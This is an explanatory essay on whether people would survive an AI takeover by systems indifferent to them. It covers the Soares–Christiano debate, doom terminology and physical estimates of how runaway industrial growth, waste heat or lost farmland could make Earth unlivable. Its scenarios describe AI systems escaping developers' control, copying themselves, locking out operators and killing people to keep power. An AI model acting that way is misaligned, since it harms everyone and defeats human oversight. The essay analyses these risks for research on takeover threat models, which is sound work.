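# Human survival if AI systems ignore people instead of targeting them

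## What it means for AI to ignore people

Much of the research on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence concerns the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will escape their developers' control and end up running the world. Researchers disagree about how likely that is and whether people would survive it. The second question depends partly on why anyone would die. A system that controlled the world's factories, land and power plants could kill people without being hostile to them. It could build so much that the planet no longer supported human life, much as a city spreading over a marsh kills the frogs. Or it could have no conflict with people and leave them alone. Some of the disagreement arises because writers on the subject often use the same words for different things.

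### The terms

An AI takeover happens when AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over the world's resources. For example, AI systems installed to run a manufacturer's plants might copy themselves onto other firms' computers, lock out the operators and keep going until no government or army can reverse what they do. A dictator who conquers the world with obedient AI systems has not brought about an AI takeover, because a person still gives the orders. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also excludes cases where AI systems buy their power from people and largely keep their side of the bargain.

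A death is incidental when the activity that caused it had another purpose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives an example in which machines become the main producers and consumers in the economy, solar panels earn more per field than crops do, and people starve. Killing is deliberate when it is a goal in itself or a means to gain or keep power, as when an AI system releases a lethal virus so that nobody is left to switch it off.

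Deaths caused by an AI system are incidental rather than targeted if killing people was not its purpose, even if it foresaw the deaths. For example, a system might take over farmland only to generate electricity, and predict to the week when the last harvest will fail. The resulting deaths would still be incidental.

Critch and Tsimerman apply the test of intent strictly. If someone sets out to kill only part of the population and nearly everyone dies as a result, they class the whole catastrophe as intentional, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. Their own story of an unintentional catastrophe does not clearly count as unintentional under this test. When hungry people in the story turn to violent protest, the machines kill them as pests, and those killings look deliberate because they keep the machines in charge. It is hard to write a scenario in which every death is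 incidental, because starving people tend to resist.

Indifference and slight care describe how an AI system chooses, and neither implies that it feels anything. An indifferent system gives no weight, for or against, to whether people live. Suppose it has to choose between two sites for a power plant, and the river site is a dollar cheaper than the desert site but would poison a city's water, while the desert site would harm nobody. The indifferent system builds by the river. A system with slight care would, for whatever reason, give up a very small share of its resources to keep people alive. It would pay the extra dollar to build in the desert, but might well refuse to pay a tenth of its budget. The reason could be a faint preference left over from training, or the expectation that some other party will reward it for sparing people. Redwood Research counts both as slight care.

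These definitions mention hatred only as one possible motive for deliberate killing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also separates danger from hostility. Extra resources and continued operation help with many tasks, so a system may pursue them whatever its final goal is, and people can be harmed in the process. The paper adds that this does not mean every capable system will seek power.

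### Soares's question

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, responds to the common intuition that an AI with no feelings about people would not kill them. People who hold this view reason that killing takes effort and a motive, so a system without a motive would leave people alone. They also argue that Earth is a tiny part of the universe, and a system that needed materials could mine asteroids.

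In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that to survive, humanity only has to build AI systems that lack the goal of destroying it, including as a step towards something else. The systems would not have to be moral saints. One that cared only about obscure mathematics might qualify, as might one that left to explore space. The philosophers then raise objections. Most goals use up scarce resources that people also want, and people would try to control the system, which would give it a reason to resist. Even if a harmless system did leave for space, AI laboratories would go back to building one they could use, and humanity would face the same risk again.

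Soares disputes the inference that an AI with no reason to kill people would leave them alone. Living things contain energy and matter that a system can use for its own ends. The resources available elsewhere in the universe make no difference, because an indifferent system can take both the asteroids and the biosphere. It would have reason to harvest the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it used. A system could also kill people without touching them, for example by enclosing the sun to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth.

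*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humanity's position with that of chimpanzees. People clear chimpanzees' forests because they want land and wood, and enough of them are indifferent to chimpanzees or care more about other things. They do this even though they have plenty of other land.

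Soares's post also gives a different kind of reason for killing people. Humans who have built one superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) could build a rival to it, and getting rid of them may be easier than policing them indefinitely. A system that acted on this would be deliberately killing people to keep its power, so the argument doesn't apply if AI systems merely ignore people, which leaves only the argument about resources.

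That remaining argument correctly holds that an AI with no motive to kill people may still have no reason to spare them, but it leaves open whether real AI systems would be indifferent. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, raised this question in a comment under the post. He agreed that AI systems developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people, though he thought a ruined climate was a more plausible cause than an enclosed sun. But he thought sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against them would outweigh the gain from ignoring them. He considered death through complete indifference possible, but less likely than death from wars between AI systems, violence during the takeover, or AI goals that conflict with human survival.

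Soares replied that he had only meant to explain what an utterly indifferent AI would do, and that the claim that AI systems will be indifferent needs a separate argument. The two men hardly disagree about what follows from indifference.

### Two readings of "ignores people"

"An AI that ignores people" can be read broadly or strictly, and the choice affects every estimate of human survival. On the broad reading, AI systems never kill people deliberately but may still care about them slightly. On the strict reading, they give human survival no weight, which is indifference as defined above.

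"Indifference" can have a broad or a strict meaning, and readers can't always tell which one a writer intends. Cappelen and colleagues use "AI indifference" to mean the absence of a goal to destroy humanity. A system could lack that goal and still be willing to give up a little to keep people alive. The mathematician they describe fits the broad meaning, while the AI in Soares's question fits only the strict one.

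People's odds of survival depend heavily on whether "ignoring" them rules out even slight care. Under the strict reading, which does rule it out, AI systems have no reason of their own to limit construction for people's sake, so people live only if the construction happens to stay harmless or they find a way to outlast it. Redwood Research expects everyone to die in that case, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion, meaning the growth of automated factories, power plants and computers that build more of themselves. The same essay gives people much better chances if slight care is possible, because it treats slight care as likely and usually enough for people to survive.

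Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the broad reading offers much comfort. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on their book's website, they argue that an AI's other preferences would distort a faint preference about people. The AI might keep people only after altering them to suit itself. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. Overall, they expect the AI to use up the Earth for some other end, killing everyone in the process.

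Some of the examples are too mild to support the conclusion that nobody would survive. In one, an AI governs humanity forever by the values of the 2020s. In another, it indulges people's spite as readily as their kindness. Both futures are bad, but people are still alive in them. The argument therefore gives better support to the claim that slight care would not produce a good future than to the claim that it would leave nobody alive, although the examples of the nematodes and the edited humans do bear on survival.

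### What counts as doom

Extinction is the death of every human. A partial die-off kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Disempowerment means that people live on but no longer decide what happens to the world.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that a catastrophe could kill billions and still fall short of extinction, since people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would also wipe out the survivors. The death toll alone also doesn't determine how bad the outcome is, because a large, healthy population could be permanently powerless, while the survivors of a terrible die-off might rebuild. An AI takeover almost by definition disempowers people, at least for a time, so the remaining uncertainties are how many people die and whether the survivors ever regain control.

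Researchers use "P(doom)" for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, but a single figure doesn't show which catastrophe the person means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it may be extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, depending on who is speaking. Suppose AI systems hold all political power but people lead free and comfortable private lives. Cappelen and colleagues would say humanity has survived, because they count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of meaningful personal choice as failures to survive, but not the loss of political control alone. Sienicki and Sienicki would call the same world an existential catastrophe if people had permanently lost their influence over civilisation's course.

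Redwood Research defines "extinction" as the death of every human within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. The essay counts forcibly altering someone into a very different person as death, but not copying a person's mind into a computer with their consent.

Newspaper readers see little of this. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off public alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) responded by listing estimates of the chance of human extinction next to a different estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

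An informal poll in December 2025 on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, presented a scale of futures from mass suffering, through extinction, to rising inequality. Respondents picked the mildest future they would still call doom. In one option, an AI's expansion overheated the Earth, but the AI saved about a thousand people in a bunker, and their descendants later repopulated the planet. In another, an AI took control without bloodshed and human welfare rose quickly. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. One commenter did, arguing that an AI that kept humanity from settling space would destroy most of the value of the future.

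The poll had only 21 respondents, so 80% is about 17 people. Even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true share anywhere from roughly 60% to 92%, and these respondents were forum readers who chose to answer. A few probably came from LessWrong, a related site where many of these arguments began. The poll is almost no evidence of what AI researchers or the public think, but it does show that people who follow the subject closely use the word in incompatible ways.

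### Probabilities given takeover

A probability given takeover assumes that the takeover has happened and asks what comes next. An overall probability also includes the chance that it never happens. The two are connected by a multiplication:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

A hypothetical forecaster who gives AI takeover a 20% chance, and extinction a 50% chance if takeover happens, gives extinction through takeover a 10% chance. A newspaper could accurately quote the forecaster as saying either 50% or 10%. Christiano's warning during the September alarm, as Axios reported it, also had two steps. He expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and if control is lost, "most people could die".

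An overall probability of extinction from AI would also have to include deaths without a takeover, for instance in a war that people fight with weapons AI helped to design. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that an estimate can leave out such a scenario only if it explicitly assumes that the scenario has zero probability. Redwood Research's estimates are all conditional on a takeover, so they have to be converted before they can be compared with an overall figure.

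The two readings of "ignores people" add a further condition. The strict reading calls for the probability of extinction given takeover and indifference. The broad reading calls for the probability given takeover and no deliberate killing, which is an average over systems that care at least slightly and systems that do not care at all:

P(extinction) = P(care) × P(extinction given care) + P(indifference) × P(extinction given indifference)

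Every term here is conditional on a takeover without deliberate killing. Unless care makes matters worse, the result cannot be higher than the strict figure. The gap depends on how likely AI systems are to care at all and whether a little care is enough to keep people alive. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts on both points will get nearly the same number from either reading, while someone who agrees with Christiano can get very different numbers.

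## How industrial growth could make Earth unlivable

The danger an indifferent AI poses to people depends largely on how much it builds. Redwood Research lists several ways industrial expansion would kill people by default: boiling the oceans, taking apart the biosphere for energy or material, taking apart the Earth itself, or killing people who get mildly in the way. Some of these need far more industry than others. Equipment on sale today is enough to replace a wheat field with solar panels, while a structure that captured even a few percent of the Sun's output would need more material than the Moon contains.

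Energy use gives a rough scale for comparing the dangers of industrial growth. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). One doubling would bring that to 40 terawatts, and ten doublings would multiply it by about a thousand. Counting doublings puts the dangers roughly in order, but their dates depend on how fast the industry grows.

### Food and water

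People could starve while the climate is still much like today's. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an unintentional catastrophe, this happens without an AI takeover. Companies hand their correspondence to language models, which are more patient than human staff, and customers who reach a person ask for a machine. Humanoid robots become cheap and common, and people make friends with them. Campaigners call for robot rights, joined by robots whose makers trained them to argue for those rights, and more and more jurisdictions give some robots the same legal rights as people. Politicians come close to promising that they will approve whatever policies their AI advisers propose, and some countries later allow AI systems to stand for office. In 2030, unionised robots start joining the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends for those who built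 and backed them.

This scenario can happen without any machine disobeying its makers, and the public welcomes much of it. But industries in which robots serve robots come to dominate the stock market, and people become a minority of voters. They cannot stop region after region from replacing farmland with solar panels, which earn more. In some regions, pollution also rises to levels that are toxic to people but harmless to machines. Once the world gives up agriculture, most of the people still alive die within a few years.

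A single field could plausibly be worth more under solar panels than under crops, because a good panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight that hits it into electricity, whereas most crops store less than a hundredth of it as food. The argument that all farmland would be converted is weaker. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the food that eight billion people eat supplies less than one terawatt, about 4% of today's energy use. A machine economy hundreds of times larger than today's could easily spare that much. For everyone to starve, people in every country would have to lose their money, their votes and their land, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why no country would keep its farms.

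After a takeover, AI systems would control the land and wouldn't have to outbid anyone for it. The physicist Tom Murphy estimated on his blog, Do the Math, that covering all the world's land with solar panels of 20% efficiency would produce about 7,000 terawatts, and he asked where people would then grow food. That output is about 340 times the world's energy use in 2022, so a solar-powered industry that started at the 2022 level would need all the land between its eighth and ninth doubling.

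Half the land would be covered one doubling before all of it was. Farmland might not be covered first, because deserts are sunny and empty, and an AI could also float solar panels on the sea. But fields are flat, cleared and close to roads, and famine would begin when harvests fell short of what people need, well before the last field disappeared.

Inland cities and irrigated farms could run short of fresh water well before the planet as a whole grew hot. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat. An industry cooled only by evaporation would need around 4,000 cubic kilometres of water a year by the time it gave off 300 terawatts, which is four doublings from now. People withdraw roughly that much from rivers, lakes and wells today for all purposes. Industrial plants on the coast can use seawater, so this is an upper limit on the demand for fresh water at that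 size.

### Greenhouse gases and pollution

The greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere warm the Earth far more than the heat from engines and power plants does. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) compares the two. Averaged over the Earth's surface, these gases trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, while energy use releases about 0.04 as heat. Energy use would have to double about six times before its heat matched the current effect of these gases.

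An AI industry that ran on coal, oil and gas would first damage the climate through its emissions. It might well start with these fuels, because it would inherit the power plants people built. The Nation (2025), in an opinion article, reports that data centres use electricity about 48% more carbon-intensive than the American average, and that three gas plants for a Meta data centre in Louisiana are meant to run for 30 years. People made those decisions, but an AI that took over the plants and didn't care about people would have no reason to close them early.

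The most extreme way greenhouse gases alone could make the whole planet unlivable is a runaway greenhouse. As the surface warms, more water evaporates, and water vapour traps heat. Eventually the air holds so much vapour that the heat the planet sends to space reaches a limit, however hot the surface becomes. If the planet absorbs more energy than that limit, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) puts the limit at around 300 watts per square metre, and the Earth absorbs only about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter without adding to the incoming energy, so the paper finds that emissions are unlikely to set off a runaway. It does not rule out an abrupt shift to a very hot, humid climate short of a runaway, and it considers severe warming a real possibility.

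Pollutants such as smoke, solvents and heavy metals are harder to place on the scale. An indifferent AI would save money by leaving the filters off its chimneys, since machines do not breathe. Critch and Tsimerman give no figure for how much pollution it would take to kill people, and no single figure could cover such different poisons. Pollution from today's industry already kills people near its source, but even a great many local poisonings might not kill everyone. For that, the pollution would have to spread worldwide and stay there.

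### Waste heat

Clean power would eliminate exhaust but still produce heat, because nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. A moving car, for example, stirs the air, and the air is left slightly warmer when the eddies die away. The few exceptions Murphy names, such as light beamed into space and the energy stored in a tall building, are small.

I'd Rather Be Writing's *book review if anyone builds it everyone dies* summarises a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which an AI builds more and more fusion reactors until the Earth is too hot for people, though not for factories. The AI uses the oceans as coolant, and they boil away. Later the AI turns the planet's matter into more factories, solar panels and computers.

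The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. If machines add heat, the surface warms until it radiates the addition away. Balbi and Lingam set the energy coming in equal to the energy going out, and get:

warming/T0 = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

- T0 is the average surface temperature before the machines add their heat, about 288 kelvins (15 °C). The warming is the rise above it, also in kelvins; a rise of one kelvin is the same as a rise of one degree Celsius.
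- Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface of the Earth, oceans included.
- S is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre.
- A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3.

The 4 next to Q is there because the Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, but has four times the disc's surface area. The average square metre therefore receives 340 watts, reflects 30% of it and absorbs the other 238 watts. The formula compares the waste heat with those 238 watts. The greenhouse effect cancels out because Balbi and Lingam assume that it is equally strong before and after the waste heat is added.

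Turning the formula round gives the heat that a particular warming requires. For a warming of 12 kelvins, the surface has to go from 288 to 300, a ratio of 1.042. Raised to the fourth power, that is 1.177, so the waste heat must equal 17.7% of the absorbed sunlight, or 42 watts per square metre. Today's 0.04 watts would have to double ten times. The same calculation for all three of the paper's thresholds gives:

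| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat (W/m²) | Total power (terawatts) | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Biodiversity collapses worldwide | 20 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 12 K | Heat stress makes large regions unlivable for people | 42 | 22,000 | 10 |
| 42 K | The oceans begin to be lost | 172 | 88,000 | 12 |

The evidence for these thresholds is uneven. The 6-kelvin figure, which applies to rapid warming, comes from simulations by Strona and Bradshaw (2018) in which the loss of some species caused the loss of others that depended on them. The 12-kelvin figure comes from Sherwood and Huber (2010), who calculated when heat and humidity would stop people and other placental mammals from shedding body heat. Better farming or medicine would not change this bodily limit, though air conditioning could protect people while it ran. Some regions would stay cooler than others, so neither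 figure marks the point at which everyone dies.

With 42 kelvins of warming, the average surface temperature would be 57 °C. Water vapour could then rise high enough for sunlight to split it, and the hydrogen would escape to space. Estimates from climate models differ by about 10 kelvins either way on when this starts, so the threshold could be anywhere from roughly 125 to 224 watts of waste heat per square metre. Waste heat would reach that range after 11.6 to 12.5 doublings from today's level, a difference of less than one doubling.

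*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses a much higher limit, an average surface temperature at the boiling point of water. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, reaching it would take about 430 watts per square metre and between 13 and 14 doublings. This limit is a poor guide to human survival because people would die several doublings earlier.

### What the simple model leaves out

Balbi and Lingam expect their formula to underestimate the warming. They compared it with earlier climate simulations of the continental United States and western Europe at 1.2 watts of waste heat per square metre. The formula gave 0.36 kelvins of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in the simulations. The agreement is decent for such a simple model, but the comparison only tests warming of about half a kelvin, and the thresholds lie at 6 kelvins and above.

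The formula's main omission is feedbacks. It holds the albedo and the greenhouse effect fixed, though both would change as the planet warmed. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) increased the sunlight in a three-dimensional climate model of the Earth. Ice and snow melted, so the surface reflected less light. The air held more water vapour, which trapped more heat. Clouds formed higher up, where they trapped more heat than they kept out. Air sinking over the subtropics worked against this warming, because it was so dry that heat escaped through it easily.

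The cooling held off a runaway for longer than simpler models had predicted, but the model found no stable climate above an average of about 375 watts of sunlight per square metre, only 10% more than today's 341. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, cite a different climate model that stays stable with an increase of more than 21%, and suspect that clouds explain most of the difference.

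Extra sunlight is a reasonable stand-in for waste heat. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a paper about planets heated from within by tides, counts internal heat towards the runaway limit in the same way as absorbed starlight. Since the Earth absorbs 70% of the sunlight it receives, increases in sunlight of 10% and 21% correspond to about 24 and 50 watts of waste heat per square metre. A runaway could therefore begin after nine or ten doublings, when the simple formula predicts only 7 to 14 kelvins of warming.

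The bottom row of the table therefore puts the danger to the oceans much too late. It may also describe the wrong process. In the simulations by Leconte and colleagues, the upper atmosphere stayed so cold and dry that little water escaped to space before the runaway began. The oceans would end up as vapour in the air, and the surface would be far too hot for any animal.

Even large errors of this kind change the number of doublings by only a few. If the true warming were twice what the formula gives, the 12-kelvin threshold would be reached one doubling earlier. If machines somehow turned only a tenth of their energy into heat, all the thresholds would be reached a little over three doublings later. The formula also gives the warming after the climate has settled, but the oceans warm slowly, so actual temperatures would take time to reach that level. And because it gives a worldwide average,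 it doesn't show the extra warming where factories cluster. In some large, dense cities, waste heat already adds noticeably to local warming.

### Whether energy use has to keep growing

None of these thresholds matters if energy use levels off first. Abbot and Malani argue that an economy can grow for a very long time without using more power. Economists measure output in money, so a new painkiller can add a lot to output while using hardly any more energy. Power use rises only if population and income per person together grow faster than efficiency. In their model, a small change in how quickly new ideas become harder to find determines whether the world reaches the heat limit in under 200 years or never reaches it.

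*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* argues the opposite, that efficiency cannot overcome the limit. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A more efficient machine does more with each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat, so efficiency saves the climate only if total energy use stops rising.

That depends on what the economy is for. Abbot and Malani have human economies in mind, where birth rates fall and people can spend extra income on things that need little energy. An AI with a modest, finite goal might also stop expanding before its waste heat reached any of the thresholds. But if more computation always helps an AI achieve its goal, it will use the energy it saves to run more machines. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, describe this as an extreme case of the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency makes production cheaper and demand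 grows until the savings are gone. They expect AI to cut waste heat at first, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships. Once automated production is several times as large as human production, they expect its growth to outweigh the savings. They illustrate this with a curve that is not fitted to data.

Overheating might also slow the industry that causes it. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* (2025) presents a model in which waste heat damages production, and growth continues in the long run only if someone deals with the heat. An indifferent AI would take that damage into account because it would reduce the AI's own production.

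Machines can stand far more heat than people can. By the laws of thermodynamics, a power plant whose hot side runs at 900 kelvins can turn at most 68% of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 288 kelvins, and about 67% when they are at 300. That 12-kelvin warming would make large regions deadly for people but lower the plant's maximum efficiency by only about one percentage point. Droughts, storms and rising seas would do further damage, but the AI could easily lose less by putting up with them than by stopping building.

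### Solar power, shade and space

How much industry heats the Earth depends on the source of its power as well as the amount. Fossil and nuclear fuels release energy that would otherwise stay stored in the fuel, so all of it adds to the Earth's heat. Solar panels mostly collect energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. Zhu and Zhu therefore conclude that solar power is thermodynamically safe.

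Balbi and Lingam show that solar panels also heat the Earth, because they are usually darker than whatever they cover and absorb some light that would have been reflected into space. The added heat is Q = P × (A − As)/(1 − As), where P is the solar power the panels absorb, A is the Earth's albedo (the share of sunlight it reflects), and As is the share of light the panels reflect. If A is 0.3 and the panels reflect nothing, each watt they absorb adds 0.3 watts of heat, while each watt from a nuclear reactor adds a full watt.

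Solar power is still better for the climate than nuclear power after accounting for the panels' own losses, but by a smaller margin. For example, a black panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity adds 1.5 joules of heat for every joule of electricity, about half the three joules added by a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity.

If an AI covered the whole planet, oceans included, with perfectly black panels, the formula gives a warming of 27 kelvins. To reach 12 kelvins, the panels would have to cover about 41% of the Earth's surface, which is more than all its land. These figures overstate the heating, since clouds reflect much of the light before it reaches the ground. A solar-powered industry on land would therefore use up the farmland before it overheated the planet. Fusion plants take up much less land, so a fusion-powered industry could leave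 most farmland intact and still make the climate deadly after nine or ten doublings.

An AI might shade the Earth so that industry could release more heat. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space. But Abbot and Malani point out that even blocking all sunlight would delay the limit only slightly if energy use kept growing exponentially. It would remove the 238 watts per square metre that the Earth now absorbs. With warming held to 12 kelvins, industry could then release 280 watts per square metre instead of 42, which allows less than three extra doublings of energy use. Crops would not grow in the dark, so everyone could starve even if the AI kept the temperature comfortable.

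Moving industry into space changes the result much more, because a factory far from Earth radiates its heat in all directions and almost none of it reaches the planet. Abbot and Malani note that power plants and factories could leave Earth while people stayed, and the limit on waste heat would no longer apply. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests moving AI data centres into orbit for this reason, with radiators to shed their heat. Energy sent back to Earth would still warm it, as Balbi and Lingam point out about space mirrors and panels that direct extra power to the ground.

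Zhu and Zhu warn that cooling a data centre in space is hard. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a data centre that gives off gigawatts of heat would need several square kilometres of radiators. Rocket launches also release heat on Earth, so a data centre has to run in orbit long enough to keep more heat off Earth than its launch released.

An AI that did not care about people would move its industry to space only if that suited its goals better than staying on Earth. The constant sunlight and plentiful room there might be reason enough. But the first rockets and factories have to come from Earth, so whether the climate stays livable depends on most of the growth moving to space within about the first nine doublings. Even then, people might not be safe, because the AI could keep using Earth as well.

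### The Sun and the living world

An industry that spread through the solar system could still kill people by cutting off their sunlight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes a frozen Earth. This would happen if the industry took the Sun apart or built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most or all of the Sun's light.

Human energy use would have to double about 44 times from today to match the Sun's entire output. Murphy calculated that a shell only four millimetres thick, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would take an Earth's worth of material. A partial sphere would need less. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) considered one a little over twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is. It would generate 4% of the Sun's power from 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Because it would lie beyond the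 Earth's orbit, it would not block our sunlight, but it would send some heat back inwards and warm the Earth by less than 3 kelvins.

A sphere built around the Sun, inside the Earth's orbit, would block sunlight but might not freeze the planet. Machines on the sphere would turn the energy they use into heat, which the sphere would have to radiate away. The Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared radiation. Plants cannot use infrared for photosynthesis, so people would run out of food even if the Earth stayed warm. For the Earth to freeze, the AI would have to store the energy, send it elsewhere or dismantle the Sun.

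The numbers support Christiano's view that a ruined climate matters more than an enclosed Sun, as long as the industry grows on Earth. The industry could make the climate deadly after doubling nine or ten times, but it would have to double more than thirty more times to enclose the Sun. If the industry moved into space early, the climate might stay livable and the loss of sunlight could become the greater danger.

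Soares also describes a scenario in which an AI uses living things as fuel. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to that area in a day, though he warns that he had not checked the figure for years. An AI could use the extra energy to think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Probes that leave sooner can reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands.

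Taken at face value, the ratio means that all life on land holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same land. That energy would last the world roughly 40 years at today's rate of use, but only two weeks if the rate doubled ten times. A young industry that was short of power could therefore benefit from burning forests and crops, but a large one would gain little. Christiano calls the gain from burning the biosphere a rounding error next to what an AI would gain by developing as fast as possible without protecting the climate. Living things would be even less useful as building material, because carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen are far more plentiful in rock, water and air.

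Taking apart the Earth itself would come much later. Lifting all of its matter out of its gravity would take about 2 × 10³² joules, roughly the Sun's total output in a week.

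## How fast expansion could go and how much warning it would leave

People's chances of survival depend much more on how fast energy use doubles than on the exact temperature that would kill them. Nine or ten more doublings could make the climate deadly if most of the growth happens on Earth. World energy use has lately grown by one or two percent a year, and at that pace ten doublings would take several centuries. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would take ten years, and one that doubled it every week would take ten weeks plus the time the sea needs to warm.

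### Machines that build more machines

The supply of labour limits how fast physical production grows, because companies cannot manufacture workers as they do machines. Robots that could do every job in mines, factories and building sites would remove that limit, because they could also build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth that might follow into three stages.

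At first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and advising on each step. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would perform more like their best colleagues, firms would run better, and people who lost office jobs would take up manual ones. Robots then replace the workers, and factories begin to multiply without human labour. In the last stage, the machines shrink to the atomic scale, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

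The note estimates how long equipment in the early robot factories would take to produce its own value in new goods. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Factories without people could run day and night, and AI management might speed them up by a factor of two to four, so the estimate falls to a year or less. Another calculation assumes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the need to build new factories for the robots would raise the doubling time to a year or two, and cheap AI planning would bring it back to about one. These figures are rough, and the main text gives about a year while the appendix concludes that a few years is likely.

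Producers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. Based on past cost declines in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. It suggests that robots could at most double every few days or weeks, based on how fast organisms reproduce. Bacteria can double in hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, while rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks.

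Animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they have an advantage over robots because their food already contains most of the molecules they need to build their young. Robots need refined metals and computer chips, which come from long chains of factories.

The estimate of how quickly producers learn gives a better idea of how fast an industry could be growing before the climate became deadly. Suppose an industry starts at today's level of energy use and doubles in the first year, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. After nine doublings, it would be growing eight times as fast, doubling every six or seven weeks, and the climate would be close to deadly. It would reach weekly doublings only after about 17 doublings, or after six if its growth rate doubled after every doubling.

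Forethought's calculation reaches doubling times of days more easily because it starts from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Their number could double about 30 times, a billionfold increase, before they used 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which leaves room for a great deal of learning. Mines, steelworks and power plants already exist in large numbers, so they have far fewer doublings ahead of them. Forethought concedes that such equipment could hold the robots back.

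### Growth rates from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as the ore, coal and electricity that steelmakers buy. Other tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. With both kinds of table, researchers can calculate how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production.

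A single imaginary industry is enough to explain the method. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents of equipment to be in place. After paying for materials and repairs, the industry has 45 cents left to spend on new equipment, and 45 divided by 75 gives a growth rate of 0.6 per year. At that rate output doubles in about 14 months. With many industries the same balance becomes

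x = Ax + Dx + gKx

- x lists the yearly output of every industry.
- A holds the materials and services used up per dollar of output.
- D holds the equipment and buildings that wear out per dollar of output.
- K holds the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of output.
- g is the growth rate.

Binder solves this for 398 American industries to find the mix that allows the highest g. That mix contains far more machinery and metal than today's economy. Binder keeps current production methods and replaces only the workers, then adds the costs of a real economy one at a time. The table gives the resulting annual growth rates for plants that run around the clock with normal maintenance stops, and for plants that never stop.

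| Costs included so far | With maintenance stops | Without any stops |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and installing equipment | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Goods for people to consume | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The rates of 0.59 and 0.95 correspond to doubling times of 14 and 9 months, and Binder expects a robot economy to fall between them. The last row describes an economy that still sets aside some output for human customers. An indifferent AI would have no reason to do that, though it might spend some of its output on projects that don't expand industry, such as computing for its own sake.

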